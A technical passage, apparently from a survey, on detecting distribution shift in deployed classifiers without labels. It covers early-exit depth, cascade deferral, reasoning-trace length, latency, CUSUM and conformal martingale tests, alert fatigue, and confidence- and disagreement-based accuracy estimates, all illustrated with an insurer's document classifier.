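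mean depth = Σᵢ i nᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ.

Suppose a network has 12 layers, and 80% of inputs exit at layer 4 and the rest at layer 12. The mean depth is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 layers. If a shift lowers the share of early exits to 60%, the mean rises by 29%, to 7.2 layers.

The mean depth is the abstention rate in another form. The classifier at layer 4 answers when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains and passes the input on. If c is its coverage, the mean depth is 12 − 8c, so it adds no information to c. In a window of 500 inputs, the expected number of early exits is 400, with a standard deviation of about 9. A fall to 300 is a change of about 11 standard deviations, and so is the corresponding rise in mean depth.

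Exit depth can still reveal shifts that the abstention rate misses, because the exit threshold often lies elsewhere in the distribution of scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' coverage test detected a shift at thresholds that 40% of inputs pass, while coverage looked normal at the threshold that 90% pass. An early exit that half of inputs take is closer to where the test detected the shift than a review threshold that sends 10% of documents to a clerk.

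Exit depth also misses the same problems as a confidence score. It cannot reveal a pure concept shift because, as *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) notes, exit rules based on confidence or entropy do not depend on the correct answer. It also misses confident errors. Bajpai and Hanawal argue in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that early exits are more prone to overconfidence than full networks because they use less refined features. In an experiment in their *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025), a 24-layer network was given a language task with two possible answers, and at layer 4 it assigned the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of inputs. With an exit threshold of 0.7, those inputs would be among the fastest, and the network would answer all of them incorrectly.

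### Exit depth under shift

Some shifts do make early-exit networks slower. Bajpai and Hanawal trained a network on one set of short texts labelled by sentiment, applied it to film and business reviews, and found that its confidence at the intermediate exits was lower. When the confidence threshold for exiting is fixed, lower confidence makes inputs exit later.

*OccamNets* (2022) reports how often an image classifier with several exits stopped at the first one. It did so for 54.6% of familiar test images, 39.4% of images in a test set with unbiased backgrounds, where the background no longer helped predict the object, and 13.1% of images with backgrounds absent from training. An alarm on exit depth would have caught both changes easily, but it would have wrongly ranked the set with unseen backgrounds as harder than the unbiased set. On the images with unseen backgrounds, the first exit would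 have been right 51.7% of the time, but its confidence was usually too low for the network to stop there.

Other shifts make the network faster as its answers get worse. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal added random noise to photographs and measured how quickly and how well a model trained on clean photographs captioned them. The table shows two of the five early-exit methods they tested. Speed is relative to running the full network, and the caption score measures overlap with human-written captions.

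| Noise level | Speed, BEEM | Caption score, BEEM | Speed, JEI-DNN | Caption score, JEI-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.60× | 38.6 | 1.58× | 36.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.71× | 34.7 | 1.68× | 31.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.82× | 30.6 | 1.74× | 26.1 |

All five methods became faster as the noise increased. BEEM's time per token (the word or part of a word the model writes at each step) fell by 12% between the lowest and highest noise levels. A monitor that raised an alarm only when responses slowed down would have missed this shift, so an alarm on exit depth needs both an upper and a lower limit.

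Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) help explain why depth is a poor guide to difficulty in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*. They calculated how much computation an ideal rule would use if it knew the labels and stopped at the first exit with the right answer. For one network on CIFAR-10, this rule used 26% of the full network's computation on clean images and 44% on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

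Most of that increase came from images that no exit classified correctly, which the ideal rule sends through the whole network. Their share rose from 3.7% to 19.9%, which accounts for about 16 of the 18 percentage points. A rule based on confidence cannot identify these images. Mehra and colleagues found that on corrupted images, confidence became a less accurate guide at every exit, and practical rules more often stopped before the first exit that would have classified the image correctly. The depth an operator observes may therefore rise too little, or fall, when inputs become harder.

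### Deferral in cascades

A cascade first runs a model that needs little computation and calls a second, often larger one only when the first model's confidence is low. The share of inputs that the first model passes on, called the deferral share, is its abstention rate. Suppose the insurer's classifier takes 50 milliseconds, and documents with confidence scores below its threshold go to a larger model that takes another second. If the classifier defers 10% of documents, the mean response time is 150 milliseconds. If the share rises to 15%, the mean rises by a third, to 200 milliseconds.

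Common summaries of latency can hide this change. The median is 50 milliseconds before and after, because most documents don't reach the larger model. The 95th percentile, the time that only one request in 20 exceeds, is 1,050 milliseconds in both cases, because the slowest 5% of requests all use the larger model. An operator whose dashboard showed only these two figures would not see that the deferral share had risen by half.

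Deferral can also shorten the time inputs spend in the network. *Know What You Don't Know* adds a second classifier at each layer that detects hard inputs and sends them straight to an expert, which can be a larger model or a person. If more hard inputs arrive, more of them leave at shallow layers, so the mean exit depth may fall while the expert's queue grows. To interpret the depth, an operator would need to count the inputs the network answers separately from those it defers.

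In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) tested cascades of two networks of the same design on unfamiliar images. The second network runs only if the first one's uncertainty lies in a band around the threshold for accepting or rejecting an input, where a second result is most likely to change the decision. The band contained 20% of familiar images. With one cascade, an image took 50.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 39.7 for one network alone and 84.2 for both.

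When half of the images showed things from outside the known classes, the cascades slowed down in some cases. Xia and Bouganis suggest this happened because more of the unfamiliar images fell inside the band, and they call slowdown under shift a general problem with early-exit methods. But a more extreme shift could make responses faster. If the first network is so uncertain about most inputs that they lie beyond the band, the system rejects them without running the second network, and the abstention rate would approach 100%.

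A system that corrects its own slowdown also removes a signal of distribution shift. Xia and Bouganis removed the slowdown by using unlabelled live data to reset the band so that it again contained 20% of inputs. After such a reset, 20% of inputs reach the second network, whatever they look like. The method in *CEEBERT* also adjusts its exit threshold in use, and settled on one after a few thousand inputs. At the insurer's volume, exit depth would reflect the original threshold for only a few days. The operator can preserve the signal by logging the first model's confidence for every input and counting how many scores fall below the original threshold.

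### Output and reasoning length

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so its response time is roughly the time to process the prompt plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. If the prompt takes half a second and each token takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 400 tokens takes 8.5 seconds and one of 800 tokens takes 16.5 seconds. Models trained to reason write a long trace of their working before the answer, so most of their response time can depend on the trace's length.

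Longer traces often go with wrong answers. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks. On every benchmark, the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers. The two distributions overlapped substantially, so length was more useful for judging groups of answers than single answers.

Even a sizeable loss of accuracy may change the average output length across a group of requests only slightly. Suppose correct answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,000. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the mean length rises from 550 to 600 tokens, or 9%. With a standard deviation of 600 tokens, a monitor averaging over 500 requests would detect this rise about 59% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. A few more customers asking for detailed explanations instead of yes-or-no answers could produce the same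 rise with no loss of accuracy.

The relation between length and correctness also varies with the task. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested eight models on five benchmarks. In the best case, output length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.965, for a model without reasoning training. Earlier work by Devic and colleagues found 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and credited the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi argues that answer format, such as multiple choice or open-ended, explains the results better. If so, a shift in format could change how length relates to accuracy as well as how common long answers are.

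On some tasks, output length is barely related to answer quality. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found a statistically significant correlation between trace length and answer quality in only two models, and both correlations were below 0.2. In one of them, Kimi K2, longer traces were associated with slightly better answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes that reasoning models often write more on harder problems but sometimes generate thousands of unnecessary tokens on easy ones.

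The most direct evidence on unfamiliar questions comes from mazes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes produced by one algorithm. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, so the number of A* steps exactly measures a maze's difficulty. On new mazes from the same algorithm, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer on harder mazes.

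The researchers then gave the model 100 grids with no walls, which were the easiest problems possible but unlike anything in the training data. The model solved five, and on some grids it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On another unfamiliar type of maze, trace length was unrelated to difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it requires. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the same maze experiments.

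The experiments support only part of that conclusion, which would make length a promising shift signal. Length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar mazes, and some traces became extremely long. To detect moderate shifts, however, a monitor would need length to rise steadily with distance from the training data, and the experiments do not show this. The model was also far smaller and more specialised than commercial assistants, which are trained on a much wider range of problems. For an assistant, the share of responses that reach the token limit may be worth measuring separately, since a few extremely long traces would barely change the median length.

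If unfamiliar questions make a system abstain more often, its average output can instead get shorter. A refusal is often only a sentence or two, and Davidov and colleagues' method abstains by stopping a solution partway through. The lengths of abstentions and completed answers therefore need to be recorded separately.

### Why wall-clock time is a poor record

Wall-clock time is the time between a request and its response, and much of it can be spent waiting. For a simple queue with one server, random arrivals and exponentially distributed processing times, the mean response time is s/(1 − ρ), where s is the mean processing time and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. If processing takes 100 milliseconds on average and the server is busy half the time, the mean response time is 200 milliseconds. A 29% rise in computation per request, as in the early-exit example, increases this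 to about 360 milliseconds, but so does a 44% rise in traffic with the same kind of inputs.

Batching can hide a change in computation. Servers often process many inputs together, and some return results only when the whole batch has finished. If 20% of inputs need all 12 layers, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Almost every response then takes as long as running all 12 layers, and latency hardly changes if the share of such inputs rises to 40%.

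Response time can also change when the inputs do not. A faster processor reduces the response time for every request. A cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, makes repeated requests faster until someone empties it. Longer prompts are a change in the inputs, but the operator can count their tokens directly.

*LatencyPrism* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the latency of language models in production. According to the paper, normal latency varies too much across workloads for a fixed alarm margin, such as 15% above the usual time, to be practical. The system instead learns what latency to expect and can adapt to types of workload that were absent from its training data. This suits its purpose of keeping a service within its promised response times, but a shift monitor may need to report those new types of workload.

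No published study appears to have tested latency itself as a detector of distribution shift in production. The experiments on early exits, cascades and reasoning traces measured computation or length on fixed datasets, and none reports a false-alarm rate or detection delay for an alarm on response time. The case for using latency this way is an inference from those experiments.

Exit layer, deferral and token counts are better records of computation than latency because queues, batching and hardware do not normally change them. They are also easy to test. The binomial calculation used for abstentions also works for deferrals, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare output lengths with those in the calibration data. However, the counts still depend on the model and its settings. Some models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and Althoubi cites a provider that accepted a request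 to change this setting and then ignored it. Operators should therefore log the model version and reasoning setting with each count, and collect a new baseline when either changes.

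## Checking continuously: false alarms and detection delay

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single window. The insurer checks four windows a day, or 1,460 a year, so it should expect about 15 false alarms a year from its abstention count alone. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or 70%.

For a monitor that never stops, a more useful measure is the average run length, the average number of inputs before a false alarm when nothing has shifted. With independent windows of 500 documents and a 1% false-alarm rate per window, it is 500/0.01 = 50,000 documents, or 25 days. Individual waits vary widely. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) simulated a detector designed to run for about a million observations between false alarms. A quarter of the false alarms came before 320,000 observations and another quarter after 1.56 million.

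A longer average run length means a longer detection delay. If the insurer raises the alarm level from 67 abstentions to 73, false alarms fall from about 13 a year to one. Detecting a rise in the abstention rate from 10% to 15% then takes just under ten hours on average, up from seven. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes more than five days on average, up from 1.3.

Papers on drift detection often report the mean time to detection, but this average includes only the shifts the detector caught (Komorniczak, 2026, *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*). A detector that misses difficult shifts can therefore look fast, so the share of missed shifts matters too.

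### CUSUM

The insurer's window test discards each count when the next window begins. Seven windows in a row with 60 abstentions each would raise no alarm because the threshold is 67, although 420 abstentions in 3,500 documents is almost four standard deviations above the expected 350.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. The insurer chooses a normal rate p₀, here 10%, and a rate it wants to detect p₁, here 15%. An abstention is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, so each one adds ln 1.5 = 0.405. An answer is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 times as likely, so each one subtracts 0.057. The total never goes below zero:

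Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), where ℓₙ is 0.405 for an abstention and −0.057 for an answer.

When the total is zero, an answer doesn't change it. An abstention raises it to 0.405, and eight answers in a row bring it back to zero. If the total could go below zero, it would fall by an average of 1.09 per 100 documents at the normal abstention rate. At an abstention rate of 15%, it rises by an average of 1.22 per 100 documents.

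The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h. When there is no shift, this kind of CUSUM processes an average of at least eʰ documents before a false alarm, so a threshold of 11 guarantees an average of at least about 60,000 documents, or 30 days. After a rise to 15%, the total takes roughly 11/0.0122 = 900 documents, or about 11 hours, to reach the threshold.

The guarantee is very loose in this example. A standard approximation puts the true average run length at about 6.5 million documents, or almost nine years, and the delay at about 830 documents. If the insurer can accept a false alarm about every 30 days, a threshold of 6.3 is enough. The table gives approximate figures for several monitors. Those for the window test are based on a shift that can begin at any point in a window.

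| Monitor | Average documents before a false alarm | Average delay, rise to 15% | Average delay, rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 500, alarm at 67 | 56,000 | 630 | 2,800 |
| CUSUM tuned to 15%, threshold 6.3 | 60,000 | 450 | 2,500 |
| CUSUM tuned to 12%, threshold 4.8 | 60,000 | 560 | 1,800 |
| CUSUM tuned to 15%, threshold 11 | 6.5 million | 830 | 10,000 |

CUSUM detects shifts faster than the window test at a similar average run length, and tuning it to the smaller shift adds little delay when the shift turns out to be larger. A CUSUM tuned to 15% is slow to detect a rise to 12% because its total tends to grow only when the abstention rate is above 12.4%. For the shift to which the CUSUM is tuned, doubling the average run length between false alarms adds only ln 2 = 0.69 to the threshold, or 57 documents to the delay. To detect falls in the abstention rate as well, the insurer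 would need a second CUSUM tuned to a lower rate.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes CUSUM for making very strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. A small error in p₀ can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. If the true normal rate is 11.2% instead of 10%, the average run length at a threshold of 11 drops from 6.5 million documents to about 75,000. If the true rate is 13%, which a calibration sample of 500 with 50 abstentions can't rule out, a false alarm occurs about every 2,500 documents.

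### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test is a form of CUSUM that needs no separate estimate of the normal rate. For each new value x, it adds x − x̄ − δ to a running total, where x̄ is the average of the values so far and δ is a tolerance. The value x could be a confidence score, or 1 for an abstention and 0 for an answer. The test raises an alarm when the total is more than λ above its lowest point. With x̄ fixed at 10%, δ at 0.024 and λ at 24, this is the same test as the CUSUM with a threshold of 11. In normal use x̄ moves with the data, so a slow rise in the values also raises x̄, which partly masks the rise.

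ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values that grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. It splits the window at many possible points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the two averages at any split differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older values. Komorniczak describes ADWIN as a detector that works on a classifier's error rate, which requires labels, but the insurer could apply the same calculation to abstentions. After an alarm, the new abstention rate becomes the baseline, whether or not anyone has investigated the cause.

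### Tests that stay valid at every moment

We can also understand a CUSUM as a series of bets. A bettor starts with €1 and stakes their entire wealth on each document, at odds that are fair if the abstention rate is 10%. An abstention multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 and an answer multiplies it by 0.944. Since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, the expected wealth stays at €1 as long as the rate is 10%, which makes the bettor's wealth a martingale. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the rate has changed.

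Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce such winnings. If Sₙ is the wealth after n documents, then without a shift

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

If the alarm goes off at €100, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1%, no matter how often the insurer checks. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. Zhang and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee for a monitor that tracks the loss itself, but that monitor needs some labels.

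The drawback is that the bettor's wealth usually shrinks while the abstention rate is stable. After five quiet days, their wealth would typically be around 10⁻⁴⁷ euros. If the abstention rate then rose to 15%, reaching €100 would take about 9,300 documents, or nearly five more days. CUSUM avoids this long recovery because its floor at zero resets the bettor's wealth to €1 whenever it falls lower. But CUSUM has no lifetime guarantee and limits only how often false alarms occur on average.

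These bets still assume a known normal rate. Conformal test martingales remove that assumption by betting on ranks. The monitor gives each input a score, such as its distance from the nearest training example. It then computes a p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Vovk and colleagues bet against this even spread by multiplying wealth by

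f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is 1 to bet on high p-values, −1 to bet on low ones and 0 to place no bet. With ε = 1, a p-value of 0.9 raises wealth by 40%, and one of 0.2 lowers it by 30%. They split the money among the three values of ε and move a little between them after each observation, because the direction of a future shift is unknown.

One test of the method used models that predict the quality of wine from its chemistry. The models were trained on white wines, and the martingale ran on 1,000 more white wines before the stream switched to reds. With distance from the training examples as the score, the martingale reached a wealth of 100 after a median of 29 red wines. With scores based on prediction errors, which need labels, the median ranged from 55 to 720. The label-free score was fastest here because the two kinds of wine are chemically distinct, and it would have been just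 as fast if the models had predicted red wine perfectly.

The choice of bet matters when a shift is small. If the insurer scored each answer only as 0 and each abstention as 1, a constant bet with ε = 1 would lose about 2% per document even after the abstention rate rose to 15%, because the stake is too large for such a weak signal. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) studied streams of this kind, in which the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes at an unknown time. It found that existing conformal martingales worked in simple cases, but other bets could make them much more efficient.

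Recent work has focused on shifts that begin after a long quiet period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, treat the betting as a choice among three investments and restart the strategy repeatedly, with no settings for the operator to tune. In their experiments, the delay depended much less on when the shift began than with earlier methods. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that a stricter false-alarm limit still lengthens the delay, because it requires more evidence after the shift.

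### Choosing the reference data

The basic conformal method adds each new input to the reference data against which it ranks later inputs. After a shift, the reference data gradually fill with shifted inputs, and the ranks of new shifted inputs start to look ordinary. In some of the wine experiments, this made the martingale stop growing several hundred observations after the switch to red wine.

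A monitor that ranks live inputs only against each other cannot detect a shift that is already present when monitoring begins, because those inputs are exchangeable. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal martingales missed a harmful shift of this kind. When the shift came a little later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, although accuracy fell by more than 10%. Vovk and colleagues ran the martingale on calibration data first, which gives it a baseline.

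Keeping the reference data fixed prevents this contamination but makes the ranks dependent. Suppose four calibration scores divide the range of scores into five gaps. The first live score has a one-in-five chance of landing in any given gap. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the chance that the next score lands there too rises to two in six. A monitor that still used one in five would raise false alarms because of quirks in the calibration sample. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, base their bets on these exact conditional chances. They also prove that a calibration sample of fixed size limits the detection power of every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution, no matter how much live data is collected.

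A sliding reference, such as the previous seven days, can hide slow drift. Suppose the insurer's abstention rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 10% to 15% over 50 days. The previous seven days are on average four days old, so the current day's rate is only 0.4 points above theirs, or eight abstentions a day. Chance variation in that difference has a standard deviation of about 15 abstentions. A daily alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off on only 3% to 4% of days during the drift. The CUSUM with a fixed reference and a threshold of 11 would typically raise an alarm after about three weeks, when the rate had reached roughly 12%.

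A sudden shift is easy to see against either reference on the first day. A week later, the sliding reference contains only shifted data, so its alarm stops even if nobody has fixed the problem. The fixed reference keeps triggering alarms until the insurer replaces it, which is inconvenient when the change is harmless. The insurer can run both comparisons and replace the fixed reference only after someone has checked labelled examples of the new documents.

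### Daily and weekly cycles

Routine cycles also break exchangeability. Suppose the abstention rate is 8.4% on weekdays and 14% at weekends, when customers send more photographs, and the insurer receives 2,000 documents every day. The weekly average is 10%, so a calibration sample from a whole week gives the right overall rate. But a CUSUM with p₀ = 10% and a threshold of 11 would take about 1,250 documents on average to raise an alarm at the weekend rate, so it would go off on most Saturdays.

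The insurer can avoid this by using a different p₀ for each part of the week. At the weekend, it would compute the two increments from a normal rate of 14%. Each rate needs its own calibration data, and yearly patterns such as a hail season need several years of data. Vovk and colleagues also suggest shuffling the inputs in batches before testing. Shuffling each day's documents removes the difference between morning and evening post. Removing a weekly cycle requires shuffling a full week of documents, which could delay an alarm by up to a week.

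Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring and found 18 that offer methods for measuring drift, but they list distinguishing real drift from seasonal variation, batch effects and noise as an open problem.

Dependence between neighbouring documents also causes false alarms, and it affects a CUSUM with a high threshold much more than the window test. With the bundles of five from the earlier example, the CUSUM's average run length would fall from 6.5 million documents to between 50,000 and 100,000, because a few bad bundles in a row can raise the total sharply. The false-alarm guarantee from Ville's inequality also fails, because the odds are no longer fair once one abstention makes the next more likely. The insurer can treat each bundle as one observation, or set the threshold by replaying long stretches of past traffic with the bundles intact.

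### Several signals at once

Each extra signal adds its own false alarms. If abstentions, input drift and exit depth each have an average run length of 60,000 documents and their false alarms are independent, together they raise a false alarm about every 20,000 documents, or every ten days. The insurer can restore the original rate by making each threshold stricter, much as the Bonferroni correction does for separate features.

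Requiring two signals to agree also reduces false alarms, but less so when one problem can affect several signals. If three independent window tests each have a 1% false-alarm rate, two or more raise a false alarm together in only 0.03% of windows. But all three signals come from the same documents, so one batch of smudged pages can set off several at once. Vovk and colleagues use a limit that holds even for dependent signals. With three martingales that each raise an alarm at 100, the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03. The chance that at least two martingales raise one is at most half that number, or 1.5%. The agreement rule also misses any shift that moves only one signal, such as a change in page layout that leaves confidence unchanged.

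Another option is to average the bettors' wealth. If every bet is fair given all that the monitors have recorded so far, the average is also a martingale, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a threshold of 100 is still at most 1%. If only one of three bettors is winning, its wealth must reach about 300 to bring the average to 100, which takes (ln 3)/0.0122 = 90 more documents in the CUSUM example.

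Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census records with 14 features and no drift. A population stability index alarm set at 0.2 went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and almost never with 250 or more. This fits the index's known sensitivity to small samples. The paper's other results are less convincing. It reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its full tables list the same counts with and without it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run at the 5% level, went off on fewer than 1% of days, although correctly testing even one feature should have produced alarms on about 5%.

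### Ignored alerts

If the insurer has four real shifts and 15 false alarms a year, at most about one alarm in five is real. With three signals and no correction, there would be about 44 false alarms a year, and at most one alarm in twelve would be real. Staff who investigate each alarm soon learn that most are false.

Engineers described frequent false alerts in interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Many of their teams had alerts on every feature and prediction. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had meant getting up at night. Teams silenced alerts when too many were false, and so risked missing a real fall in performance. Experienced engineers preferred to keep the alerts and filter them by eye, because they had learned the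 usual patterns. New colleagues had to shadow them before going on call alone. One company was building a second model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. Such a model could learn to hide the early signs of a rare distribution shift, because engineers would rarely have acted on similar alerts before.

The engineers called any alert that went off while the model was performing adequately a "false positive". Many of these alerts may have been correct detections of harmless shifts, and a stricter statistical threshold would not remove those. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that an alert has little value if engineers can't tell what changed, how serious it is or what to do about it.

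Alert thresholds are often hard to set. One engineer in the interviews said that "no one knows how to set" them. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Respondents mentioned both noisy alerts and the work of setting thresholds, though only about a third of them answered the question about challenges. The later review found 15 sources that report such problems, and it lists merging duplicate alerts from a single failure among the problems still unsolved.

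A few hours' delay in an alarm may matter little when finding and fixing the problem takes days. About 44% of the survey's respondents said this took one to two days, and about 40% said it took from three days to more than a week. For the insurer, raising the CUSUM threshold from 6.3 to 11 delays the alarm for a rise to 15% by less than five hours. If its documents are independent and its normal rate is 10%, the same change reduces false alarms from one a month to one in almost nine years.

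## Judging without labels whether a shift harms accuracy

An operator can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones before the labels arrive only by assuming something about the shift.

Suppose a chain of garages starts sending the insurer a new form that combines a repair estimate with a request for payment. The form makes up 10% of the post, and the classifier labels it an invoice with a confidence of 0.85. The error rate on everything else is 3%. The overall error rate falls to 2.7% if the form is also an invoice under the insurer's rules, but rises to 12.7% if it is an estimate.

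The documents, answers, confidence scores and response times are identical in the harmful and harmless cases, so every statistic computed from them has the same distribution in both. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time in the harmful case also goes off 90% of the time in the harmless one.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Labelled calibration data and unlabelled live data determine an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if an assumption about the shift lets them also determine p(y | x) for the live inputs. The covariate shift assumption does this when the live inputs resemble inputs in the calibration data. It doesn't help with the garages' form, because the calibration data contain no forms like it.

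Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a simple classifier labels a page an invoice if it shows a payment deadline and an estimate if it doesn't. In the calibration data, half the pages are invoices, and a deadline appears on 90% of invoices and 30% of estimates, so the classifier's error rate is 20%. Later, the share of pages with a deadline falls from 60% to 45%.

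Under covariate shift, a page with a deadline is still an estimate 25% of the time, and a page without one is still an invoice 12.5% of the time. The error rate is then 0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 12.5%, or about 18%. Under label shift, invoices must have fallen to 25% of pages, and the error rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

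### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence score. It equals the true accuracy if the scores match how often the answers are right, but a shift often breaks this match because models tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

A variant assumes only that the amount of overconfidence stays the same. If the average confidence score falls by four percentage points, the operator estimates the new accuracy by subtracting four points from the accuracy measured on the calibration data.

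Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses a threshold t instead of an average. They set t so that the share of calibration inputs scoring below it equals the error rate on those inputs. The share of live inputs scoring below t is then the estimated live error rate. If the insurer's classifier would get 5% of all calibration documents wrong, t is the score that 5% of them fall below. If 9% of a day's documents fall below t, the estimated error rate for that day is 9%. This estimate equals the abstention rate the classifier would have if it abstained on every input scoring below t.

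ATC requires the number of right answers below t to equal the number of wrong answers above it, so not every answer below t has to be wrong. Among 2,000 calibration documents, for example, 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones might fall below t, with another 40 wrong answers above it. If a shift then causes 80 more errors, all above t, the estimate stays at 5% while the true error rate rises to 9%.

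Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets after rescaling each model's probabilities to fit the calibration data. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for some of the shifts.

| Shift | Average confidence | Change in average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
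| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but in five of the seven its average error was larger than the two-percentage-point rise in error rate that the insurer tolerates. ATC did worst when familiar categories contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds absent from training. The garages' new form is a shift of this kind.

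Labelled examples of past shifts help only if future shifts resemble them. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues used labelled shifts within the original subgroups to correct the accuracy estimate based on the change in average confidence. On new subgroups, the correction reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without correction.

### Disagreement between models

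Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and count how often their answers differ on live inputs. Under certain calibration conditions, this disagreement rate equals the error rate. But both models can make the same mistake, and the disagreement rate doesn't include those cases. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the disagreement rate estimated accuracy better than average confidence did on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where it was off by 6.6 points on average, but much worse on Amazon reviews, where it was off by 17.9 points.

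Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan published in 2023, fine-tunes further models to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the live inputs. If they can disagree much more on live inputs than on fresh inputs from the original source, the training data do not determine the right answers for the live inputs, and the deployed model's answers there are partly guesses. However, the operator has to keep the training data and fine-tune models during monitoring.

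D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, is a cheaper successor by Nguyen and colleagues. It has three steps.

1. **Train.** The researchers train a network whose last layer gives a mean and a variance for each category's raw output, where an ordinary network gives a single number. The deployed model's answer is the category with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a random window of m unlabelled inputs from held-out calibration data. For each input, they draw raw outputs at random from the last layer's distribution, convert them to probabilities and draw an answer from those. The disagreement rate is the share of the m inputs for which the drawn answer differs from the deployed model's. They repeat the draw 5,000 times and keep the highest disagreement rate. Doing this for 1,000 windows shows how high the maximum normally gets.
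3. **Deploy.** For each window of m live inputs, the monitor computes the maximum in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the calibration values, for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

This procedure is closer to monitoring confidence than it sounds. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the draws spread over the categories. At a temperature of 1, which the researchers used on three of their four datasets, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the model's is one minus the model's confidence in its answer. The draws for different inputs are independent, so the highest disagreement rate depends only on the confidence scores in the window. If the model is 90% confident about each of 50 inputs, the highest of 5,000 disagreement rates is typically 28%, and if its confidence drops to 80%, the highest is typically 42%. If a shift makes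 the model wrong but leaves it just as confident, the highest rate does not change.

The theoretical guarantees apply to an ideal version of the method, which searches all models accurate on the original data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If there is no concept shift, as the guarantees assume, a harmful shift makes more disagreement possible, because a perfectly accurate model would disagree with the deployed one more often after the shift.

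The reverse does not follow. Nguyen and colleagues try to establish it by also requiring that disagreement rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance, and no real shift can meet the condition. With the garages' form, for example, another model might fit the training data equally well and call the form an estimate. That disagreement exists whether or not the insurer's rules agree with the deployed model.

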